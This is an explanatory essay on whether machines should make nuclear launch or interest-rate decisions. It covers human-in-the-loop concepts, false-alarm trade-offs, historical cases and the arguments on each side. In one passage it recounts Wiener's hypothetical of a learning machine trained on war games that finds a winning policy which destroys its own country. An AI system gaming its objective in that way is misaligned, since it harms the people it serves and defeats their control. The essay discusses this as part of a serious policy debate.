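# Should Machines Decide on Missile Launch or Economic Policy? The Arguments for Human Control

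## Which decisions, which machines, and where the human stands

Governments rely on machines to help make some of their gravest decisions. Satellites, radars and computers detect missile launches, and statistical models forecast inflation. People still make the final decisions. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and a committee of central bankers votes on the interest rate. Engineers, soldiers and economists have long disagreed about whether a machine should ever make the final decision. The two cases are useful to compare because both depend heavily on automated information but differ in almost every other way.

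### Five steps in a decision

Any such decision has five steps. A person or machine collects data (sensing), works out what the data mean (assessing), proposes a response (recommending), gives the order (authorising) and carries it out (executing). These steps adapt the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which names four kinds of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. The five steps split selection into recommending and authorising to mark where software stops advising a person and starts acting in that person's place. Software that only selects, summarises or recommends is called decision support.

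Designers can automate each step separately and to any degree. A household smoke alarm automates sensing and assessing and leaves the rest to whoever hears it. American officers want similarly selective automation for nuclear forces. According to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), one Air Force general wants AI to help with the executing step by finding the fastest and safest route for sending an order to the forces. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, wanted software to help with the recommending step by letting planners draw up options in minutes instead of hours. Both insisted that people keep the decision.

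### A reported missile attack

Nuclear command and control is the network of people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. In the American network, infrared satellites look for the heat of a launch, and ground radars then track the missiles in flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the network gives the official name for this pairing as "dual phenomenology", meaning two independent sources that work on different physical principles, so that a single fault is unlikely to cause false readings from both.

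Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a persistent critic of fast launch procedures, worked out a minute-by-minute timetable for missiles coming from Russia. The table condenses his timetable from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). NORAD is the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack.

| Minutes after launch | Step | What happens |
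|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensing | A satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust and alerts the warning teams |
| 4 | Assessing | Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4 to 10 | Recommending | If confidence is medium or high, officers reach the president, describe the options and recommend one |
| 10 to 17 | Authorising | The president deliberates; radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15 |
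| 17 to 17.5 | Authorising | The president names an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18 to 22 | Executing | The Pentagon sends the order; crews check its codes and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | Executing | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president therefore has about seven minutes, and the radar confirmation arrives partway through. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who allow less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risk, estimates that the president has two to three minutes at best to weigh the options once officials have established that an attack is under way.

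This timeline assumes a flight of around 30 minutes. Missiles from submarines near the American coast might arrive in half that time, but the president in Blair's account doesn't give the order until minute 17. Either the earlier steps would have to be much faster, or the order would come after the first explosions.

### Launch on warning and second strike

Blair's timetable describes launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. States hurry because land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions the enemy knows, so a state that waits may lose them. The alternative is a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that survived the attack. These forces are mainly submarines, because an attacker cannot easily find them. In the timetable, submarines begin to fire only at minute 35 to 40, after the first warheads have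 exploded. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a partly automatic system meant to secure retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership.

American officials have argued about launch on warning since before they had the sensors for it. The National Security Archive (2019), a group that publishes declassified records, documents a dispute in the Carter administration in the late 1970s. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wanted the option in the war plan because he thought it would make attacking the silos less attractive to Moscow. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, opposed this because he thought the warning systems were not good enough to establish that the silos were under attack. Brown's view prevailed. Ronald Reagan then issued a directive saying that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but that Soviet planners should never be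 sure that it would not launch on warning.

That ambiguity persists, and the terms are also used inconsistently. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treated "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" as the same thing. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reserves "launch under attack" for a response that follows the first explosions, and adds "ride out", in which the president waits until the enemy's strike is over. A president confident in the submarines can wait for proof. Critics of prompt launch want to make that wait compulsory. Its defenders reply that a president with both options can already choose to wait, and that having both strengthens deterrence.

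### An interest-rate decision

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, steers the economy mainly through the federal funds rate, the interest rate banks charge one another for overnight loans. Raising it makes borrowing more expensive, which slows spending and eventually inflation. The Fed's decisions follow the same five steps. Statistical agencies survey prices, wages and jobs, mostly once a month, and later revise some of the figures. The Fed's economists use the data to make forecasts and draft alternative decisions for the Federal Open Market Committee, which votes. To carry out the decision, the Fed changes the interest rate it pays banks on their reserves, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York trades in the money markets to keep the federal funds rate within the chosen range.

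At a typical meeting, on 28 October 2026, the Committee voted ten to two to keep the interest rate range at 3.75 to 4 per cent, as Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections* (2026) reported, although inflation was above the Fed's 2 per cent target. The dissenters, Cook and Hammack, wanted a quarter-point rise, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). All twelve voters had much the same data but disagreed about how to respond to it.

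The Committee had raised the rate in September, for the first time in three years. By late October, the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, could report only that credit had tightened for some businesses and households. Economists usually expect the main effect on inflation to come a year or more after a rate change, though they disagree on the exact delay.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle from detection to action, and the usual vocabulary describes where a person stands in it.

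With a human *in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons gives the example of certain "fire and forget" guided missiles, which find their own way to a target an operator has picked. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on American warships can work this way, tracking and shooting at incoming missiles unless its operator intervenes. With a human *out of the loop*, no person can step in between the system's detection and its action. A car's airbag, for example, inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash, too fast for anyone to stop it.

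The airbag also shows how a lack of time can blur the categories. A supervisor with two seconds to press a stop button is on the loop in name, but Human Rights Watch counts weapons with such limited supervision as fully autonomous.

A president who authorises a launch counts as a human in the loop even if software did all the sensing, assessing and recommending and the president accepted its output unchecked, an error that psychologists call automation bias. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have promised some form of human control over nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), but they have not agreed on a definition of it.

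### Kinds of software, and what they do today

"Machine" can mean at least three things in these debates. *Fixed-rule software* follows instructions written by a programmer, such as reporting a launch if a heat source is bright enough and moves fast enough. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can read the rule to find out why, but the rule can fail in situations the programmer didn't foresee. A *machine-learned classifier* sorts inputs into categories using a rule it learned from many past examples. It can pick up patterns that a programmer would miss, but its output is harder to predict when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Either kind can serve as a narrow system, which is one built for a single bounded task.

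A *large language model*, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from enormous amounts of text and can attempt almost any task that a user can put into words, including assessing a crisis or recommending a response to one. It may give different answers when asked the same question more than once.

Missile warning still depends largely on rule-based software, the oldest of these technologies. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes systems in which this software identifies a launch and its trajectory, and human operators check the result. Learned classifiers are also on the way. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) cites software that the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks by an object's speed, shape and altitude.

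The Pentagon has since asked industry for software that merges radar, satellite and intelligence data into alerts, each with a confidence score, within five seconds of receiving the data (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The alerts should suit a human in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated process. The software is a tool for sensing and assessing, and Peck discusses it in connection with missile defence, where the response to an alert is to fire an interceptor.

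Central banks automate the same early steps. The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model recalculates its estimate of current economic growth as new figures come out, without manual adjustment. The Fed's staff also run simulations on a large computer model of the American economy. Committee members read the results and vote as they see fit.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, and a simple model with invented numbers shows why.

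Suppose software scores every suspicious event by how much it looks like a missile launch. Harmless events (sunlight on clouds, a forest fire) average 0, real launches average 3, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so some harmless events score higher than some launches. Someone must choose the score at which the alarm sounds. At 1.5, the system wrongly reports about 7 per cent of harmless events and misses about 7 per cent of launches. Raising the threshold to 2.5 cuts false alarms to 0.6 per cent of harmless events, but the system then misses 31 per cent of launches. Lowering it to 0.5 cuts missed launches to 0.6 per cent but raises false alarms to 31 per cent.

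The same choice arises with two sensors. Assume that each has a one in a hundred chance of giving a false alarm and the same chance of missing a real threat, independently of the other. If the alarm sounds only when both sensors agree, false alarms fall to one in ten thousand, but misses nearly double, to about two in a hundred. If either sensor alone can set off the alarm, the effect is reversed.

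Only better information lowers both error rates at once. If a new sensor moved the average score of real launches from 3 to 5, a threshold of 2.5 would keep both error rates at 0.6 per cent. Until then, where to put the threshold depends on how bad each error would be, which data about missiles cannot settle. Nuclear planners face a related pair of demands throughout the command system. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never without that order, which Hays calls the "always/never rule".

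Central bankers face this problem too, since they can raise rates against a burst of inflation that would have faded by itself, or wait too long while a lasting one takes hold. But they can often delay a decision to gather more evidence. According to Xinhua, an economist at the bank Natixis argued before the October meeting that a pause would let the Fed find out whether the recent high readings were part of a larger trend.

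### Speed, reversibility, frequency and feedback

The most obvious difference between the two decisions is speed. A president deciding whether to launch on warning has minutes, while the Committee has weeks between meetings. Some economic decisions are faster. For example, American stock exchanges halt trading automatically when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day.

On *reversibility*, Blair states in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on launch authority that there is no way to reverse the president's order once it has gone out. Missiles in flight cannot turn back, although bombers can. The Committee can undo a vote at its next meeting, and *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* (Gioino, 2026) reported that traders were already betting on a December rise after the October decision. But reversing a vote does not restore jobs or businesses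 lost in the meantime.

*Frequency* determines how much experience people can gain. The Committee meets eight times a year, and in 2027 it will vote on the rate at seven of those meetings and devote the other to strategy. No leader has ever had to respond to a large nuclear attack, though warning crews have experience with false alarms, several of them serious.

The last dimension is *feedback*, meaning how soon and how clearly a decision-maker learns whether a decision was right. After a change in interest rates, the evidence arrives over many months, mixed with the effects of other events, and nobody sees what a different rate would have done. Missile warning gives quick and clear feedback on false alarms, because no warhead lands within half an hour. It has given no feedback on missed attacks, because no such attack has taken place.

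## The case for requiring a human decision

Almost nobody in American public life argues that a machine should authorise a nuclear launch. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in its 2021 final report. But it also urged the government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, calls the launch decision "a distinctly human responsibility" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

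Conservatives who favour a large role for AI also want humans to make the decision. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) argues that military planners should use AI models to estimate how China would respond to an American strike. If the models predict this better than people do, he thinks it would be irresponsible not to use them. But he would treat their output as only one input, and he rules out letting a computer decide to use nuclear weapons.

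People reach this conclusion by at least six different arguments. Some assume that machines are worse than people at judging whether an attack is real, and others would hold even if machines were better.

### Knowledge the sensors lack

The evidence about an attack includes more than satellite and radar data. It also includes whether the two governments are in a crisis and whether an attack of the reported size would make sense. The case for requiring a human decision rests on the assumption that people know such things and can use them even when nobody told them beforehand that they would be relevant. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did this in 1983 when he doubted a warning of only a few missiles.

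The computer scientist Alan Borning made this case at length in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987). He argued that human judgment played an essential part in keeping the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 from becoming dangerous. He also wrote that computers typically give no sign when they have exceeded their abilities.

Background knowledge can also mislead. Borning expected that officers in a severe crisis would be less willing to dismiss a warning as a computer error, so human judgment may offer the least protection in a crisis, when the danger is greatest. The argument also weakens as designers give machines more of the context. The Pentagon's planned alert software, for example, would draw on intelligence as well as sensors.

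### Failures that designers did not foresee

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised a different worry at the start of the missile age. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described programs that learned checkers from the record of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmer using tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

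Wiener thought it quite possible that engineers would use learning machines to control the launch button. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because the number needed to train it would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but destroyed the country.

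Borning extended the worry to ordinary software that doesn't learn. Its designers have to write a specification, which lists the situations the system may meet and what it should do in each. They cannot list a situation they haven't thought of, such as the moonrise that set off an American attack warning in 1960. A mathematical proof that a program is correct doesn't help, because it shows only that the program matches its specification.

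Backups do not always help, because they make a system more complicated. The space shuttle had four main computers in case one failed, but a software fault that could make them start up out of sync delayed the first launch. Programmers had introduced the fault while correcting an earlier one.

Reliability calculations tend to leave out such surprises. The physicist Richard Garwin, who favoured building a system for launching under attack, calculated the chance that random signals would imitate a coded launch order. He found that even a thousand stray signals a minute would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it misleading because it covered only one of many kinds of accident.

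The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* recommends keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether, because engineers cannot give adequate assurance of how it will behave. The paper also recommends minimising ordinary software wherever more dependable hardware can do the job.

Other engineers think this is too strict. Martin Moore wrote most of the software for the central computer of a system that destroys stray rockets at Cape Canaveral. In Neumann's *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985), an early online digest, he pointed out that nobody could test the system fully without blowing up a missile on purpose. He still judged the risk of failure acceptably low because of well-known techniques for making software fault-tolerant. His example supports letting software that can't be fully tested carry out an order, but not letting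 it decide when to give one, because a human safety officer made that decision at the Cape.

### Acts that nobody can undo

People control most things by watching the results and correcting course. Wiener compared operating a machine that acts faster than people can follow to having locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but patients fall because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. Operators may have a working off switch and still not learn in time that they need to use it. If the machine's action also cannot be undone, Wiener argued, its owners had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want.

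Garwin proposed a way to make a missile launch partly reversible. About 50 missiles would take off unarmed, and a coded message would arm them in flight if the suspected attack proved real. Borning objected that the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming and might retaliate.

Irreversibility is a good reason to wait for better evidence but a weaker reason to require a human decision, because a machine can wait too, and a president can order a launch within minutes. Requiring a human decision helps to the extent that it slows the process or gives someone another chance to notice a mistake. A rule imposing delay would help more. Borning discusses Bruce Blair's proposal to withhold authority for any nuclear strike until 24 hours after a Soviet attack. Submarines could survive that long, but Borning was unsure whether the communications needed to send them an order would.

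### Reluctance to kill

A person who has to order a missile launch may refuse because they find the killing abhorrent. Supporters of human control regard this reluctance as a safeguard because they assume it will prevent some launches that should not happen.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1981, Harvard law professor Roger Fisher proposed implanting the launch codes next to a volunteer's heart, so that the president would have to kill one person by hand before killing millions. When he described the idea to friends in the Pentagon, one replied that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment, and that the president might never push the button.

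Harry Truman, the only leader who has presided over nuclear attacks, provides evidence for both sides. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, shows that Truman had little part in ordering the attack on Hiroshima. A general drafted the directive, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. When Truman heard about the bombing, he called it "the greatest thing in history". On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. According to the diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, Truman said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Knight-Boyle thinks that being excluded from much of the earlier planning was probably a major reason Truman took control.

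The public's reluctance also has limits. In a survey experiment that the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60 per cent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians, if the alternative was a ground war in which 20,000 American soldiers would die. Reluctance may therefore stop only some leaders. Advocates of automatic retaliation, by contrast, object to reluctance because an enemy who counts on it may feel free to attack.

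### Someone to answer for the launch

If a state kills millions of people, others must be able to ask who decided this and why, and to blame or punish that person if the reasons were bad. A machine can print out the steps that led to its decision, but blaming or punishing it would achieve nothing. On this argument, a person must therefore make the decision.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that it is wrong to give some tasks to a computer even if it can perform them. He had become famous for ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and had been alarmed that some psychiatrists wanted to automate therapy. He distinguished calculation, which a computer can do, from judgment, which draws on a human life and its values.

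Weizenbaum also cited Wiener's 1960 article as a prediction that had come true. So many programmers had altered the big military systems over the years that nobody understood them anymore, and in his view the systems had no real authors. Officials who relied on them during the Vietnam War could believe they were making policy when nobody was responsible for the result.

A leader who switches on an automatic system bears some responsibility for what it does, just as an officer who lays a minefield is responsible for the mines. But the leader would be answering for a policy adopted perhaps years earlier, and couldn't explain why a particular warning justified a launch. Responsibility for that judgment would be spread among engineers, contractors and earlier governments.

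### Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, raised these concerns in a lawsuit against the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. Backed by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, he asked a federal court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. His complaint defined launch on warning as any procedure for firing missiles on an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun.

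Johnson argued that a peacetime launch on a mistaken warning would start a war without Congress, which has the power to declare war under the American constitution. He also argued that launch on warning unlawfully handed a computer the president's discretion as commander in chief. At the appeal hearing in *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (Ninth Circuit, 1985), his lawyer agreed that Congress could fix the first problem by approving the policy, but said that it could not fix the second.

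The government's lawyer replied that military policy was a matter for the president and Congress, which had funded the relevant research and equipment. He argued that presidents may commit forces to conflicts limited in time and scope, and that a nuclear launch would be limited in time. "It would be very limited in time for everyone," a judge answered. But the judges also pressed Johnson's side on whether such a capability existed yet, and one suggested that the technology to respond quickly would deter an attack.

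The district court dismissed Johnson's case in 1984 because it raised political issues that judges were not competent to decide. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 on another ground, as the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported. It found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions.

Johnson then sued again. According to Borning, he alleged that the defence secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability, and that the short warning times in effect delegated the president's power to subordinates. The dispute reached the appeals court again in 1988, and Judge Beezer wrote the opinion. No court has ruled that launch on warning is unconstitutional, so Johnson's question about delegating the decision to a computer remains legally unanswered.

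### Two automated sides

The arguments so far concern one state's machine, but Borning thought that the nuclear forces of two hostile states behave in some respects like a single system, because each side watches and responds to the other. American forces raised their alert during the false alarm of June 1980, and officials could not promise that a future false alarm would not start a cycle in which the Soviet Union and the United States each raised their alert in response to the other.

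An example with invented numbers shows how automation could speed this up. Suppose each side's software keeps its forces one alert level above the level it detects on the other side. Each response takes ten seconds, and level 5 means launch. A false report puts side B at level 1. Side A goes to level 2, B to 3, A to 4, and B launches 40 seconds after the false report. After that first error, both programs have worked as their designers intended. The American officers in June 1980 needed more than three minutes to cancel their alert.

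Trading programs reacted to one another in a similar way during the stock-market crash of May 2010. People can also escalate without computers. Borning cites as a precedent the chain of alerts and mobilisations that led to the First World War. That chain took weeks, so governments had time to intervene, though they failed to.

Designers could build limits into the software. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) suggests that the nuclear powers hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear war. Each side would then have to believe that the other's firebreaks worked. Shanahan warns that a state could be destabilising merely by appearing to reduce human oversight.

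### Frightened, tired or reckless people

Critics of human control reply that people make poor decisions under these conditions. A president may be asleep when the warning arrives and then have only a few minutes to decide whether to launch, while software designers can spend years calmly deciding what a machine should do. Borning himself expected such short decision times to worsen judgment, and cited worrying figures on alcohol and drug abuse among American personnel with access to nuclear weapons. He also retold the story of a general in charge of combat operations at NORAD, the warning command, who tried to demonstrate its direct telephone line to the Pentagon. Nothing happened because he didn't know he had to dial 0 for the operator.

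Supporters of human control can accept all this and respond that states choose to leave themselves so little time, since a state with secure submarines doesn't have to launch on warning. Designers have years to think calmly, but that helps only with the situations they imagine.

A harder objection is that the person who decides may be unfit to do so. Knight-Boyle traces the president's sole authority over nuclear use to a 1948 policy, which the Defense Department reaffirmed in 2024. That authority rests largely on tradition and on the president's role as commander in chief. Richard Nixon drank heavily and behaved erratically before he resigned, and doctors diagnosed Ronald Reagan with Alzheimer's disease five years after he left office. In a 2023 poll, 61 per cent of Americans said that sole authority made them somewhat or very uncomfortable.

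This objection shows that requiring a human decision may be no safeguard if the person deciding is the source of the danger. But replacing the president with a machine would not remove the president's influence, because a reckless president could still decide when to switch the machine on and what it should count as an attack.

Most critics of sole authority want to constrain the president in other ways. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021), a legal article, describes the president's power over nuclear weapons as almost complete and includes a draft statute to govern it. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) proposed changing the chain of command and removing first use and launch on warning from the president's options. A law could also require a second official to agree to a launch.

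A machine might provide a check too, if it could block a launch but not start one. Software that blocked a launch order unless sensors had confirmed an attack would restrain a reckless president while still requiring a human to decide to launch. It would also block a legitimate launch whenever the sensors failed or an enemy destroyed them, so military planners would probably reject it.

### If machines became more accurate than people

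Shanahan expects AI to match or exceed human performance in more and more national security tasks, and he concedes that people will always be highly fallible. If a machine did become better than any officer or president at telling real attacks from false alarms, the argument that people can draw on information the sensors don't capture would no longer hold. The argument that machines can fail in unforeseen ways would still hold unless someone could show that the machine would stay accurate in a nuclear war. Scientific American (1985) doubted that anyone could, because such a war would be so unprecedented that some uncertainty would remain however good the equipment was. The fact that a launch can't be undone would become a reason to trust the machine's reading of the evidence, though it would still be a reason to wait.

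The other three arguments don't depend on accuracy in this sense. Even a perfect detector of incoming missiles could not establish whether to kill millions of people in return, perhaps without saving anyone, because that is a moral question on which informed people disagree. A leader's reluctance would still matter, and so would having someone to answer for the decision. Two perfectly accurate systems could still drive each other towards war, since each would correctly detect the other's preparations.

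Shanahan's defence of human control mixes the two kinds of argument. He lists abilities that he believes machines cannot replicate, including deductive reasoning, common sense and moral judgment. But computers have done deduction since the 1950s, and machines may acquire more of the abilities on the list, so his case is more secure when it rests on responsibility. Peters accepts accuracy as the test for whether to use a machine's predictions but not for whether to give it authority. He offers little argument for treating the two differently, but accountability would be a reason to do so.

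Accountability also matters for interest rates, but it is easier to reconcile with automation there. Legislators who chose to use a formula to set them could watch its results for years, defend it to voters and repeal it if it worked badly.

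## The case for trusting narrow, well-tested systems

Governments and companies already let machines take some life-or-death actions without human approval. Supporters of these systems argue that on a single, narrow task, a system with a long record can make fewer fatal mistakes than a person who is tired, frightened or short of time.

### Shutting down a reactor

A nuclear reactor's protection system carries out all five steps of a decision, from sensing to executing, without anyone's approval. Sensors measure neutrons, temperature, pressure and coolant flow. In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the readings become dangerous, the system cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds, as they also do if the power fails.

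Many plants have four separate sets of sensors and shut down when any two report danger. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each set has a one in a hundred chance of a false alarm and the same chance of missing a real danger. If the sets fail independently, the whole system gives a false alarm about six times in ten thousand and misses a danger about four times in a million, both far less often than a single set would.

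British and German engineers generally design reactors to stay safe without human action for the first 30 minutes after a fault, which is about as long as a missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows the risk of hurried decisions by operators. The emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but the operators misunderstood their instruments and reduced the flow, and part of the core melted. But when stuck circuit breakers caused the automatic shutdown to fail at the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, an operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Operators can therefore be a useful extra safeguard, provided they can start a shutdown more easily than they can prevent one.

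### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft about once a second. It divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed to estimate how much time remains. If they are 10 kilometres apart and closing at 400 metres a second, they have 25 seconds. When too little time remains, a recorded voice commands one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves, although the autopilot can do it on some newer Airbus aircraft.

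On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller, working alone at two screens, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the captain followed the controller, who didn't know about the automatic commands and repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children.

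The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the system, but only the Boeing's crew did, and they died too. The controller's plan might also have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The situation was so dangerous because one crew obeyed a person and the other obeyed a machine.

German investigators criticised the rules as well as the people, because the Tupolev crew's manuals were unclear about whether the automatic command or the controller's instruction took priority. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization told pilots to follow the automatic command even if a controller contradicted it. Engineers later made the software better at reversing a command when one crew doesn't comply. Trusting the system thus required both good software and a shared rule about when to obey it.

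### A few seconds at sea

Crews on warships don't have time to approve each shot against an incoming missile. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves at a distance of about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, the missile reaches the ship in just over 90 seconds. The Phalanx gun, the last line of defence on many ships, has a range of only about 1.5 kilometres, which the missile crosses in five seconds and a supersonic missile crosses in about two.

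Officers therefore make their decision in advance, by choosing when to switch the gun to automatic. In 1987, the Phalanx on the American frigate USS Stark was on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. In 2024, another American warship, USS Gravely, used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile fired from Yemen that had come within about a mile.

The gun can also hit the wrong target. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane towing a practice target. Both crew members survived. The gun's short range limits such errors. Errors with longer-range air defences have been deadlier. USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

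### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have found that simple formulas often predict better than experts, even when the experts have plenty of time. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts who weighed facts about a person in their heads with formulas that combined such facts in a fixed way. The formula did at least as well in all of the roughly 20 studies he reviewed, according to Grove and Meehl's later count in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

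A 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess covered 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

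In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a formula added up 30 ratings of each patient. These included impressions of the kind psychiatrists formed in their own work, and some of the ratings were quite vague. Across all 343 patients, the formula predicted the right outcome about 81 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the psychiatric staff.

The gap between formulas and experts is usually smaller. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the research in 2000 and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Of the 136 studies, Grove and Meehl scored 64 as wins for the formula, 64 as roughly equal and 8 as wins for the expert. A win required a difference at least as large as that between 60 and 50 per cent correct. In most of the studies, the experts had more information than the formula.

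In 2013, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues did the same for hiring and university admissions in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. The table shows the average correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
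| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

These averages come from only 17 studies. Under the strictest statistical correction, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not outperform it on any.

One reason for the gap is that experts are inconsistent. They give a fact a lot of weight in one case and little in the next, usually without gaining accuracy. A formula that uses an expert's average weights therefore tends to predict better than the expert. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it.

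Formulas do best when the same kind of case recurs and someone can turn the relevant facts into numbers. The weights needn't be ideal, but somebody must know roughly which facts matter and in which direction. In Meehl's famous example of an exception, a formula might correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema most Fridays, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Petrov had this kind of reason to doubt the missile warning in 1983. But people also override formulas for reasons that turn out to be irrelevant.

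Medical diagnosis resembles missile warning more closely than hiring does, because a doctor can raise a false alarm or miss a disease. *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors largely to where each sets the threshold for a positive diagnosis. Whether the rule or the doctor is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and so does the right alarm threshold in missile warning.

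### The argument for AI in early warning

Defenders of AI in nuclear command mostly want it for sensing and assessing. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people sometimes misstate the national commission's 2021 recommendation as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command. He calls this "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning, with the launch decision left to the president.

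Austin Long, a former strategic stability official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, writes in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI is good at quickly combining different kinds of data when there are many past examples, and the United States has observed many missile launches. Software could compare new infrared and radar readings with those records, then add intelligence about enemy forces' readiness and patrol movements. Long thinks the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the risk from today's semi-automated system.

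Agahi adds that AI could check sensor readings for unusual patterns that indicate broken equipment. This would be useful because technical faults caused several past false alarms.

A faster assessment could also give leaders more time. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, argues in the same ChinaTalk discussion that even a few minutes matter a lot to a president deciding whether to retaliate at once or ride out an attack. In Blair's timetable, the warning teams take about three minutes to assess the first satellite report. Software that did this instantly would add at most three minutes to the president's seven. It could not speed up radar confirmation, because the missiles must first rise above the radar's horizon.

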